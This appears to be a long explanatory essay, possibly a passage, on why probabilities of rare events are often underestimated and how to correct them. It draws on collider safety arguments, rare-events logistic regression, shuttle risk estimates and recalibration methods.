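*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies this reasoning to disasters that could kill billions of people. In its main example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the probability of catastrophe is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

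The assumed rate of flaws is probably not an overestimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat the retraction rate as a lower bound on the rate of flawed papers, since many flawed papers are never retracted, but allow that papers in the hard sciences may contain fewer errors. They also cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found mistakes in about 11% of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying.

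Such errors can occur even when the stakes are high and experts are paying attention. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the bomb's designers had left out the contribution of one form of lithium.

One test case is particle colliders, which some people feared could destroy the Earth by creating black holes or a form of matter that converts everything it touches into more of itself. Physicists had estimated the risk from such matter at a collider near New York at less than two in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, over a million times the estimated risk.

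An earlier safety argument had a gap because it relied partly on the survival of the Earth and the Moon, which cosmic rays have been hitting for billions of years. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so survival alone is weak evidence of safety. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years.

Ord and colleagues calculate how unlikely a disaster at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva would have to be, if the argument for its safety were flawed, to keep the risk acceptable. They do not estimate the probability of a disaster. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, the overall probability of a disaster must be below 1.5 × 10^-7. Even if only 1 in 10,000 such safety arguments were flawed, the probability of a disaster given a flawed argument would have to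 be below 0.15%. They call these numbers illustrative and conclude that the safety report should not be the final word.

Their method can also be wrong, and they apply the formula to that possibility as well. Suppose there is a 90% chance that people should accept the report's figure of one in a billion, and a 10% chance that the corrected figure of one in a million is right. The combined probability is 0.9 × 10^-9 + 0.1 × 10^-6, or about 10^-7. This is about 100 times the report's figure, so even strong doubt about the method lowers the corrected figure only about tenfold.

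### Are r and q just guesses?

Nobody can calculate r or q precisely, but leaving them out means assuming that (1 − r) × q is zero. In the one-in-a-billion example, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the report's figure is right to within a factor of two only if q is below about one in a million. Someone who accepts the report's figure therefore needs a reason to believe that catastrophe would be extremely unlikely even if the argument failed.

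Past cases can provide these rates for ordinary risks. If 1% of pumps fail in a year, and one calculation in 100 contains a serious mistake, a pump with a calculated risk of one in a million has a risk of about 1 in 10,000. An organisation with many past cases does not need to estimate the two rates separately. If 2 out of 10,000 pumps with a calculated risk of one in a million fail in a year, the floor for its forecasts is about 0.02%, although a floor based on two failures is uncertain.

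The harder objection is that q may be close to zero for an unprecedented disaster, since a flaw in a proof that something is safe does not make it dangerous. The philosopher David Thorstad makes a related point about the distant future in a 2025 blog post, Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)*. He objects to giving an implausible claim a probability such as 1% without new evidence and then relying on the size of the stakes. There are countless competing claims, and most must have very low probabilities because they cannot all be true.

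In a reply below the post, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell says that people reasonably disagree about which claims are implausible. Someone who starts from a very low probability cannot simply treat it as the default that others must disprove.

Assuming a value for q, whether 1 in 1,000 or zero, provides no evidence of how dangerous something is. Ord and colleagues accept that some values of q are negligible. For example, dropping a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world, and not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. A collider is different only to the extent that physicists can describe a way for it to cause harm.

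The history of collider safety arguments supports a value of r below 1 but gives little support for a large q. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, recounts how the reasons for ruling out danger from black holes changed. In 1999 physicists gave assurances that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the Large Hadron Collider might, under certain assumptions. A 2003 report argued that any black holes would evaporate at once, but in 2004 a pioneer of the evaporation theory questioned it. A 2008 paper relied mainly on astronomical evidence.

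Each time an argument failed or came into doubt, its replacement reached the same conclusion. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the survival argument, for example, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year, lower than the earlier estimate of two in a billion. This pattern would be expected if the conclusion was right and the early arguments for it were poor, but also if the researchers were looking for a particular answer, a possibility Johnson takes seriously.

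Independent arguments are the best way to lower the floor. The 2008 paper argues that black holes would evaporate, that stable ones would probably carry an electric charge and so would already have shown up through cosmic rays, and that even neutral ones would either grow too slowly to matter or have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If one argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, a second, independent argument has a 1 in 100 chance, and q is 1 in 1,000 when both fail, the floor is 10^-8. If the second argument always fails when the first does, the floor is 10^-6, the same as with the first argument alone.

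Arguments by the same group of people may share mistakes. According to Johnson, all five members of the group that reviewed the collider's safety were physicists in the theory division of CERN, which runs the collider. One of them also co-wrote the 2008 paper.

### One bad input, many wrong forecasts

When several forecasts rely on the same forecast, an error in it makes them fail together. Suppose the regional forecast is 5°C and 200 orchards each use it to calculate a 0.6% chance of frost. An insurer covering all of them would expect about one frost. If the 200 risks were independent, the chance of ten or more frosts would be less than one in a million. But all the orchards depend on the same regional temperature, which typically differs from the forecast by 3°C, so the chance is over 25%.

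The losses are concentrated on a few nights. On about one such night in 21, the region's temperature falls to 0°C or below and at least half of the orchards are likely to freeze. These nights account for about 40% of all the frosts.

Correcting each orchard's probability to 8.3% makes the individual forecasts calibrated, but the insurer can still underestimate the risk of many frosts on the same night. If it treats the 200 risks as independent, it will expect about 17 frosts and consider 100 impossible, although that happens on about one night in 21. To account for this, the insurer has to calculate the losses for each possible regional temperature and then combine the results. An ensemble makes this easy, as long as the insurer uses the same member for every orchard when it adds up the losses.

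A short record can easily miss such nights. Over 20 nights with a regional forecast of 5°C, the chance that the region never falls to 0°C is 38%. The record would still contain 4,000 orchard forecasts, but those from the same night succeed or fail together, so the earlier correction applies, with each night as a group.

Software and hardware can spread an error even more widely. Ord and colleagues mention a flaw in Intel's Pentium chip that affected between 3 and 5 million processors in 1993, and a bug in a search routine in Java's standard libraries that went unnoticed for nine years. Two analysts who get the same low probability from the same faulty routine have not confirmed each other's work. To test the result, one of them would have to use different software, and preferably a different model and different data.

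## What else leads models and experts to understate rare events?

Random errors push some forecasts up and others down. Both statistical models and human experts also make several mistakes that mostly push the probabilities of rare events down.

### Models that have seen few events

Logistic regression is the standard statistical model for yes-or-no events. It assumes that

log-odds(p) = β0 + β1 × x1 + β2 × x2 + …

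where the x's are facts about a case, such as a patient's age, and the β's are coefficients that show how much each fact matters. Software usually picks the coefficients that make the recorded outcomes most probable, a method known as maximum likelihood.

King and Zeng (2001) showed in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* that logistic regression can make rare events look too unlikely. Their motivating example was a record of pairs of countries since the Second World War, with one entry per pair per year. Only 1,042 of the 303,814 entries (0.34%) were for pairs at war. They identified two errors, one in the coefficients and one in how people use them.

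To see why the coefficients are off, suppose that hostility makes war more likely. Thousands of peaceful pairs show how hostile two countries can be without fighting. A handful of wars shows much less, and the least hostile pair among them is nearly always more hostile than the least hostile pair that could go to war. The fitted model therefore gives moderately hostile pairs too small a chance. For the simplest case, with one fact whose coefficient is known to be 1, King and Zeng derive a rough formula for the average error in β0:

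error in β0 ≈ (r − 0.5) / (n × r × (1 − r))

Here n is the number of cases and r is the share of events. For rare events the error is negative, so the odds are too low. With 1,000 cases and 20 events, the error is −0.48/19.6 = −0.024, which makes the odds about 2.4% too low.

The other error arises because people put the estimated coefficients into the formula as if they were exact. Suppose the estimate for a case is 1%, which is −4.60 in log-odds, and the standard error is 1. If the true log-odds are one unit higher, the probability is 2.7%, and if they are one unit lower, it is 0.4%. The average of these is 1.5%, not 1%. King and Zeng's correction adds

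C = (0.5 − p) × p × (1 − p) × V

to the estimate p, where V is the variance of the estimated log-odds. For this case, C = 0.49 × 0.0099 × 1 = 0.49%, which gives the same 1.5%.

Subtracting C gives an almost unbiased estimate, because uncorrected estimates for an event with a true chance of 1% average about 1.5% over many data sets. But a forecaster needs to know how often events with an estimate of 1% happen, which means grouping events by forecast rather than by true chance, as described earlier. King and Zeng recommend adding C because it gave a smaller average squared error in their simulations.

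Those simulations also suggest that large samples do little to prevent this underestimation. With 20,000 cases, of which 0.15% were events, the corrected and ordinary forecasts differed by up to 1.8 percentage points. That is the largest gap over a range extending five standard deviations either side of the average. Almost no real cases fall near the ends of that range, so the typical gap is much smaller.

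### The number of events matters, not their rarity

In *Logistic Regression for Rare Events* (2012), the sociologist Paul Allison responded to the worries that King and Zeng's article had raised. He wrote that a sample of 1,000 with 20 events is a problem, 10,000 with 200 events may be fine, and 100,000 with 2,000 events is safe, though the event rate is 2% in all three. A sample of 100,000 with only 20 events may still have substantial bias.

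King and Zeng's own formula supports this. When r is small, the error in β0 is close to −1 divided by twice the number of events. It is about −0.025 for 20 events, whether they come from 1,000 cases or 100,000. For the 1,042 wars it is only −0.0005, which would hardly matter in a model this simple. Models with more coefficients need more events.

Ordinary logistic regression can't make all its forecasts too low on the data used to fit it, because their average always equals the observed frequency. If some are too low, others must be too high. King and Zeng noticed this in their simulations, where the coefficient of the explanatory variable was too large while β0 was too small.

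A correction that raises the average forecast therefore makes it too high. The best-known alternative to King and Zeng's correction is a method by the statistician David Firth, which penalizes extreme coefficients. *Firth's logistic regression with rare events* (Puhr, Heinze and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with 100 people without a risk factor, 5 of whom have the event, and 5 people with the risk factor, one of whom has the event. Ordinary logistic regression forecasts 5% and 20% for the two groups, averaging 5.71% over all 105 people. In this simple case, Firth's method amounts to adding half an event and half a non-event to each group. The forecasts become 5.5/101 = 5.4% and 1.5/6 = 25%, and the average rises to 6.38%, which is 11.6% too high. Re-estimating β0 alone brings the average back to 5.71%, with forecasts of 4.9% and 22.8%.

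Puhr and colleagues then compared the methods on simulated data with ten explanatory variables. The table shows the results for 3,000 cases, an event rate of 1% (about 30 events), and variables with moderate effects.

| Method | Average forecast | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | Equal to the observed frequency | 0.51 |
| Firth's method | 18% too high | 0.45 |
| Firth's method with β0 re-estimated | Equal to the observed frequency | 0.52 |
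| King and Zeng's correction | 36% too high | 0.40 |
| Ridge regression | Equal to the observed frequency | 1.35 |

King and Zeng's correction always overshot by exactly twice as much as Firth's method and had the largest errors in almost every setting. It pulls each forecast towards 50%, which is far from the truth when events are rare. Ridge regression shrinks the coefficients of the explanatory variables towards zero, so it pulls forecasts towards the base rate instead. It had the smallest errors in all but one setting, but its slope of 1.35 means that it shrank the coefficients too much, which made the low probabilities too high.

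These results seem to conflict with simulations by Heinz Leitgöb, who found that Firth's method gives unbiased coefficients even with very few events. *Analyzing Rare Events with Logistic Regression* (Williams, 2018) recommends the method on that basis. But unbiased coefficients can still give biased probabilities.

A model's starting assumptions may also push down its estimate of how common something rare is. Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *When Bayes goes bad*, studied blood samples from 4,799 donors in Melbourne in late 2020, of which 77 tested positive for COVID-19 antibodies. As they added variables such as postcode, sex and age group to their model, its estimate of how many people had antibodies fell towards zero. They considered rare-events bias but traced the fall to the model's loose starting assumptions about its coefficients, which changed its estimate of the test's false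 positive rate as they added variables.

As with wrongly recorded outcomes, a small change in the false-positive rate matters a great deal when events are rare. Three of 800 samples taken before the pandemic tested positive, a false-positive rate of about 0.4%. At that rate, about 18 of the 77 positives would be false and about 1.3% of the donors would have antibodies. At a rate of 1%, about 48 would be false, and the estimate would fall to 0.6%.

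### Overfitting

A model overfits when it treats accidents of its data as general patterns. Suppose a hospital builds a model from 200 patients, of whom six died, and 30% of patients have a trait that has no effect on survival. There is a 12% chance that none of the six had the trait (0.7^6). If so, the trait looks perfectly protective, and ordinary logistic regression will give new patients who have it a risk of almost zero. With ten such traits, all independent, there is a 71% chance that at least one looks protective.

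A calibration plot of the original patients cannot reveal overfitting. Maximum likelihood chooses the coefficients that make the recorded outcomes most probable, so multiplying all the log-odds by some number or adding a constant cannot improve the fit. The calibration slope on the original data is therefore exactly 1, however badly the model overfits. Detecting the error requires new patients or a method that simulates them. *Development and internal validation of a risk prediction model*, a 2026 study of arm swelling after breast cancer surgery, reports a slope of 1.000 on its own data and 0.711 after a correction for overfitting, even though the model used a penalty to limit it.

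Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, compared several ways of building a model from 200 to 3,000 simulated patients whose true risks were known. Firth's method with β0 re-estimated had a median slope of 0.53 with 200 patients and an event rate of 3%, or about six events. With that slope, if forecasts at the 3% base rate were right, events forecast at 0.5% would happen about 1.2% of the time. With 200 patients and an event rate of 10%, the median slope was between 0.72 and 0.75.

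Adding data improves calibration only slowly. Ebrahim counted a model as reasonably calibrated if its average forecast was close to the true average, its calibration slope was between 0.9 and 1.1, and its calibration intercept was within 0.1 of zero. With 3,000 patients and an event rate of 3%, no method met this standard in more than half of the samples. According to *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025), the usual rules for choosing a sample size are based on a model's expected performance, so an individual model can perform much worse.

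Ebrahim also tested three tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained on millions of simulated tables in the hope that they will need data from fewer real patients. In small samples, two of them had slopes closer to 1 than Firth's method did, and the advantage was clear with 200 patients and a 3% event rate. The third, TabICLv2, by default divides all log-odds by 0.9, which moves forecasts away from 50%. With 3,000 patients and a true average risk of 3%, its average forecast was only about 2.3% to 2.4%.

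The same pattern appears in real patients, though it has more than one possible cause. Damen, Arshi and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission*, tested four models for hospital patients with COVID-19 on 11,338 people in nine low- and middle-income countries. Three models predicted death and the fourth predicted admission to intensive care.

| Original data | Explanatory variables | Calibration slope | Events observed / events forecast |
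|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 110 deaths among 392 patients | 4 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| China, 30 deaths among 769 patients | 12 | 0.79 | 4.36 |
| China, 19 deaths among 296 patients | 3 | 0.55 | 1.32 |
| China, 68 intensive care admissions among 763 patients | 6 | 0.37 | 0.69 |

All four slopes are below 1, as expected from overfitting. But the model with the fewest events per variable, built on 30 deaths, has the second-best slope, so overfitting is probably not the whole explanation. Age or breathing rate may also predict death less strongly in other hospitals. A 2026 study, *Prolonged Length of Stay After Lung Resection*, found slopes well below 1 at other hospitals and concluded that its data could not distinguish overfitting from weaker predictors.

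### Treating related things as independent

If two pumps each have a 1% chance of failing in a year and fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1% × 1% = 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. But pumps often share a power supply, a maintenance crew or a design flaw. In the table, each pump still has a 1% chance of failing, but some of that chance comes from a shared cause that stops every pump at once.

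| Share of each pump's risk that comes from the shared cause | Chance that both pumps fail | Compared with independent pumps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.010% | 1 |
| 1% | 0.020% | 2 times |
| 10% | 0.108% | 11 times |
| 50% | 0.503% | 50 times |

Even a small shared cause soon accounts for most double failures, because independent double failures are rare. Adding pumps then helps little. If a shared cause is behind 10% of each pump's failures, the chance that three pumps all fail is 0.100%, barely below the 0.108% for two. Someone who assumed independence would calculate one in a million, which is 1,000 times too low.

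The same mistake affects events that require several steps. Suppose a bill must pass a committee and two chambers and then be signed, and a forecaster gives each step a 40% chance. Multiplying these gives the bill a 2.6% chance of becoming law. But a bill that has passed the committee probably has wide support, which makes the later steps more likely. If their chances are then 70%, 70% and 90%, the bill has a 17.6% chance of becoming law. The same mistake can also make the estimate too high, since a win in one chamber may provoke opposition in the other.

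Models and experts can also understate rare events by counting overlapping evidence more than once. Suppose an event has a base rate of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and there are ten reassuring signs, each of which would halve the odds if they were all independent. Together they would give odds of 1 to 9,216, or about 0.011%. But if the signs come in five pairs, and both signs in a pair reflect the same fact, only five halvings are justified and the probability should be 0.35%, about 32 times as high. Naive Bayes, a simple method for sorting emails and other documents, treats every word as independent evidence, which is why its probabilities tend to be too extreme.

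People may make a similar mistake when they read more about a case. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, by Plous, describes a 1965 experiment by Stuart Oskamp in which 32 psychologists and students read a man's life story in four parts and answered the same questions after each. After the first part, they answered 26% of the questions correctly, and their average confidence was 33%. Their confidence rose with each part, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. They may have counted overlapping evidence several times, or they may simply have felt that they knew the man better.

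### Possibilities that nobody listed

Engineers often estimate the chance of an accident with a fault tree, a diagram that splits the accident into possible causes and each cause into smaller ones. For rare causes, the estimate is close to the sum of their separate probabilities. A cause missing from the tree adds nothing to the sum, so omissions can only lower the estimate.

People tend to underestimate causes missing from a list, even when the list has a category for other causes. In a 1978 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a fault tree for a car that won't start and asked what share of failures each branch caused. The full tree had six named branches, such as a flat battery, and a seventh for all other problems. People attributed 7.8% of failures to the seventh. Another group saw a tree without three of the named branches, which had received 39%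 in the full tree. The share for other problems should therefore have risen to 46.8%, but it was only 14%. Experienced mechanics made a similar error.

Suppose the causes an engineer lists have a combined probability of 0.5% and account for 53% of all failures, as in the shortened tree. The true chance of failure is then 0.94%. If the engineer assumes that other causes account for 14% of failures, the estimate is 0.58%.

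A well-known official figure of this kind concerns the US space shuttle program, which lost a shuttle on its 25th flight, in January 1986. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The chance of a loss within 25 flights would be 0.025% at the managers' figure and 22% at the engineers'.

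One disaster is weak evidence, since people look most closely at forecasts that failed, but Feynman also had the record of earlier rockets. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs. He believed careful selection and inspection might bring it below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. NASA answered that a shuttle carried people, so the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that it was close to 1 or ought to be.

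Feynman allowed for unknown causes when he estimated the risk of failure in the shuttle's main engines. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds and had failed seriously about 16 times, 13 of them in the first half of that time. Engineers had probably fixed many of the faults, but Feynman thought it reasonable to expect at least one new surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per flight, so this meant one surprise in 500 engine flights. He therefore saw no reason to put the chance of engine failure below 1 in 500 per mission, even before adding the risk from known faults that were still unsolved. NASA's management put the chance at 1 in 100,000.

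Later estimates of the risk were much higher than the managers' figure. The Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* quotes a NASA official who gave the earlier figure as 1 in 10,000, and reports that a study just after the accident put the risk at 1 in 78. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

Another NASA study, *Shuttle Risk Progression*, recalculated the early risk using what engineers had learned from 30 years of flights. The space news site collectSPACE reports the results as 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. These figures imply 2.6 expected losses in the first 25 flights, but only one shuttle was lost. With risks that high, there would be one loss or none about a quarter of the time, so the study's estimates may be right, but we can't confirm them from the flight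 record.

An overlooked cause does not fully explain the managers' low estimate of the shuttle's risk. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the rocket joints, which were not designed to erode at all. Officials treated the safe return of those flights as evidence that the seals were good enough. When the erosion reached one-third of the depth that made a seal fail in a test, they claimed a "safety factor of three". They relied on a formula for predicting erosion, although some of the measurements behind it were twice what the fitted curve predicted. The engineers knew about the same seals and gave a far higher risk, so the managers' figure probably reflects what NASA needed to be true as well as what it failed to imagine. Plous also asks whether NASA was overconfident or needed to appear confident.

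Experiments without such pressures also find that people underestimate their chance of being wrong. Plous describes a 1977 study in which people judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they implied a 1% chance of error but were wrong 27% of the time. At odds of 10,000 to 1 or more, they were wrong 10% to 15% of the time. A 20-minute lecture on odds and probability did not eliminate this overconfidence. Random error explains part of the gap, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it.

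### Don't people exaggerate small risks?

Many studies find that people instead give small probabilities too much weight. In a 1979 study by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 72% of people preferred a 0.1% chance of winning 5,000 Israeli pounds to a certain gain of 5. When the amounts were losses, 83% preferred a certain loss of 5 to a 0.1% chance of losing 5,000. The average outcome of each gamble equals the certain amount, so most people acted as if the chance were higher than 0.1%. In a formula that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, a 1% chance of a gain gets a weight of about 5.5%.

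In these experiments, the researchers told people the probability and measured how much it influenced their choices, so the results concern choices rather than forecasts. For example, someone can believe that a lottery ticket has exactly a 0.1% chance of winning and still buy it.

The tendency often reverses when people learn the probability for themselves. In experiments that Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev published in 2004, people drew sample outcomes from each option instead of reading a description. They chose as if rare outcomes were less likely than they were. Small samples explain much of this, because they often don't include the rare outcome.

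People's low probabilities can therefore be too high or too low, depending partly on whether someone has named the event for them. A question on a forecasting site or a betting market names one event, and the records described earlier show that low probabilities there tend to be too high. In a fault tree, or in an expert's claim that nothing can go wrong, the dangerous events are often ones nobody has named.

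### A base rate that has risen

A forecast can match the past perfectly and still be too low if the events have become more common. A simple rule gives the size of the error. If the base rate has changed but each fact about a case is still as informative as before, then

true odds = forecast odds × (odds of the new base rate / odds of the old base rate)

King and Zeng use this rule when researchers change the base rate on purpose. To save work, they suggest collecting every war but only a small random sample of peaceful pairs. If a sample holds equal numbers of each, a model fitted to it will give an average pair a 50% chance of war. The rule then divides the odds by about 291 to return to the real base rate of 0.34%.

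The rule also fits Ebrahim's results for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The sepsis rate was 4.9% among the patients used to build the models and 19% among those used to test them, so the odds of sepsis were 4.6 times as high in the test group.

| Forecast | Expected frequency after the base rate rises from 4.9% to 19% |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 4.4% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 50% | 82% |

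A rise in the base rate lifts the whole calibration curve above the diagonal, whereas overfitting raises the low end and lowers the high end. A 4.6-fold increase in odds corresponds to a calibration intercept of about 1.5, and Ebrahim found median intercepts between 1.2 and 1.5, regardless of the model or the number of patients it was trained on. In a study of stroke patients, the base rate fell from 80% to 55%, and every model's forecasts were too high.

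A change in the base rate probably also explains part of the worst result in the COVID-19 study, where 4.36 times as many patients died as the model forecast. About 4% of the patients used to build that model had died, compared with 9.4% in the nine countries. By the rule, this difference accounts for an intercept of about 0.9, but the measured intercept was 1.95. The patients in the nine countries were also younger (median age 43, compared with 61), which should have lowered their risk. Patients of the same age and health must therefore have been much more likely to die in the nine countries than in the original hospitals.

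When an event becomes steadily more common, its average rate over past years is lower than its current rate, even if the record is up to date. If a type of accident becomes twice as common every ten years, its average rate over the last 20 years is only 54% of today's rate. Using only the last five years raises this to 85%, but chance then has a larger effect on the estimate because the record contains fewer accidents. If two such accidents happen per year today, the five-year record contains about eight, compared with about 22 in the 20-year record.

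## How do you find the cause and correct the forecasts?

Many faults can raise the low end of a calibration plot, and they need different remedies. An insurer whose 1% forecasts come true 3% of the time may have to correct its records, find a better weather forecast, average more judgements or rescale its probabilities. The easiest checks come first because they can make the others unnecessary.

### Clean the record

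The analyst first removes every question whose scheduled date has not passed, restores any forecasts that someone dropped after learning the outcome, and checks each "yes" in the lowest bins by hand. Suppose a record has 1,000 forecasts of 1% and 25 events. If six of the 25 come from questions that closed early and are removed, and eight are "no" outcomes recorded as "yes", 11 events remain among 994 forecasts. That is 1.1%, a difference from 1% that chance could easily produce. The forecasts were sound, so raising them to 2.5% based on the original record would have been a mistake.

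### Estimate the intercept and slope

If a gap remains, its shape narrows down the cause. A logistic regression of the outcomes on the log-odds of the forecasts gives the intercept a and slope b of the calibration line.

| Pattern | Likely causes |
|---|---|
| Slope near 1, curve above the diagonal throughout | A base rate that has risen, or a forecaster who leans towards "no" |
| Slope below 1 | Random error, unreliable inputs, overfitting, or evidence counted more than once |
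| Observed frequency stops falling at the lowest forecasts | Overlooked possibilities, or mistakes in the calculation behind the forecasts |

The intercept is easy to misread when events are rare, because it is the height of the line at a forecast of 50%, which may be far from any real forecast. Suppose the slope is 0.8 and forecasts at the base rate of 10% are exactly right. The intercept is then −0.44, which looks like a strong lean towards "yes". A better measure of the lean is the line's height above the diagonal at the base rate, which is zero here.

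Estimating the slope also takes a lot of data. With 500 calibrated forecasts of 1% and 500 of 10%, its standard error is about 0.2, so an estimate of 0.8 is only one standard error from perfect calibration. Reliably telling a slope of 0.8 from 1 would take about 6,000 such forecasts.

### Split the record

A single calibration curve for the whole record can hide opposite errors. Suppose one source assigns 5% to events that happen 2% of the time, and another assigns 5% to events that happen 8% of the time. If they make equally many of these forecasts, the combined record looks perfectly calibrated at 5%.

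Splitting the record by source, subject and lead time helps show where calibration errors come from. A gap that grows with lead time suggests an error in an upstream forecast, because those errors usually grow with lead time too. A gap in only one subject may come from that subject's data or from the people who forecast it. On Kalshi, for example, Le estimated that "yes" contracts priced at 75 cents won 88.6% of the time in politics but 69.1% of the time in weather.

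Small groups also differ by chance. Le estimates that roughly half of the variation in calibration slopes between groups of Kalshi trades was noise. A common safeguard is to move each group's line part of the way towards the line for the whole record. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) gives a group with n past cases a weight of n/(n + 50), so the line for a group with 50 cases moves halfway to the overall one. This gives too much weight to a group's own line when events are rare, since 50 forecasts of 1% imply only half an event on average. Basing the weight on the number of events would be safer.

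### Rerun the forecasts with the true inputs

If the probabilities are calculated from another forecast, the analyst can recalculate them using what actually happened in place of that forecast. On 1,000 nights with a regional forecast of 5°C, the fruit grower's probabilities add up to about 6 frosts, but about 83 occur. The grower recalculates each night's probability from the region's actual temperature. If the new probabilities add up to about 83, the orchard model is right and the regional forecast caused the gap. If they add up to only 40, the regional forecast explains a little under half of the gap, and the orchard model is probably wrong too.

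The rerun should change only the input being tested. If the grower also adjusts the model using that night's orchard readings, the gap will close regardless of what caused it.

Sometimes forecasts are wrong only because an input is out of date. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested a forecasting system on ForecastBench, a collection of questions for comparing AI forecasters. Some of the questions are about whether a quantity such as a share price will be higher on a later date than on the day of the forecast. The value given in the question is from when it was written and can have changed a lot by the day of the forecast, so Murphy's system looks up the current value.

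A stale input is easy to replace. If an input is an unreliable forecast, such as one of tomorrow's temperature, the true value isn't known yet, so the forecaster has to allow for the forecast's usual error, as MOS does.

### Ask for the same judgement twice

When the forecasts are people's judgements, a slope below 1 may come from random error or from a consistent tendency to be too extreme. Budescu, Wallsten and Au based their test on a model in which each stated probability is a person's underlying judgement plus random error. A simple way to measure that error is to have a person judge the same events twice. If the person doesn't remember the first answers, the variance of the difference between the two log-odds is twice the error variance S.

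Suppose the differences have a variance of 1, so S = 0.5, and the log-odds of all the forecasts have a variance of 2.5. Random error then accounts for a fifth of the variation, and the regression formula gives an expected slope of 1 − 0.5/2.5 = 0.8. If the fitted slope is about 0.8, random error can explain it, and averaging several judgements will help. If it is 0.5, something else is also making the forecasts too extreme.

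The test misses mistakes that a person makes both times. Someone who has read a misleading report about one supplier will misjudge that supplier in the same direction both times. In the test, this would look like a consistent tendency, although the person may not be too extreme in general.

Language models are easy to test this way because each run starts without the previous answer. In one of Murphy's examples, five runs on the same question gave probabilities with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on another system built from language models, found that averaging ten runs lowered the Brier score from 0.1182 to 0.1140. Some of the error was therefore random, but this does not show how much of the remaining error is bias.

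### Change the intercept only

If the slope is near 1, the simplest correction is

new log-odds = log-odds(f) + a

which multiplies the odds of every forecast by e^a. A forecast of 0% stays at 0%. This correction needs the least data because it has only one unknown. For rare events, the standard error of a is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of events. With 20 events, the 95% interval for the odds extends by a factor of about 1.5 in each direction.

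One shortcut shifts the log-odds of all the forecasts by the same amount, so that their average equals the log-odds of the historical base rate. It doesn't require knowing any of the forecasts' outcomes. *Are Calibrated Decision Models Calibrated on Markets?* (2026), a study of forecasts for the Nasdaq-100 share index, calls this a prior shift. The study could use it after four forecasts from a new model, but estimated a slope only after 26 outcomes were known.

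The shortcut can raise forecasts far too much when most are low and a few are high. Suppose 900 forecasts are 1% and 100 are 30%, and all are calibrated, so that 39 events happen. The average of the log-odds corresponds to a probability of only 1.45%. To raise this to the 3.9% base rate, the shortcut multiplies all the odds by 2.8. The 1% forecasts become 2.7%, the 30% forecasts become 54%, and the total rises to about 79 events. It is safer to choose the value of a that makes the corrected probabilities add up to the number of events.

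### Logistic recalibration

Logistic recalibration estimates both a and b from past forecasts and applies them to new ones. Machine-learning researchers call it Platt scaling, after John Platt, who proposed it in 1999 for turning a classifier's scores into probabilities. Psychologists call the same formula the linear-in-log-odds model. Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, write it in terms of probabilities:

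new forecast = δ f^b / (δ f^b + (1 − f)^b), where δ = e^a

Logistic recalibration works with less data than more flexible methods such as isotonic regression. *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (2012) compared the two on eight problems and found that logistic recalibration did better with fewer than about 2,000 past cases. For rare events, the number of events matters more than the number of cases, so 2,000 cases may be too few for either method.

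With very few events, the fitted line can become far too steep. Platt therefore softened the outcomes, and *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the formulas. If the record has N₊ events and N₋ non-events, each event counts as (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) instead of 1, and each non-event counts as 1/(N₋ + 2) instead of 0. With no events in 200 cases, each case counts as 1/202, so the corrected forecasts average about 0.5% instead of zero. With 2 events in 1,000 cases, the softened outcomes add up to about 2.5, which makes the average forecast 25% too high. With 10 events in 1,000 cases, it is under 2% too high.

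The method also behaves differently near zero if the analyst leaves out the log-odds. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, used a version that is a straight line in the probability itself:

log-odds(new forecast) = A × f + B

For example, with A = 4 and B = −3, a forecast of 0.1% becomes 4.8% and a forecast of 1% becomes 4.9%, so a tenfold difference in risk almost disappears. If low probabilities matter, the analyst should use the log-odds.

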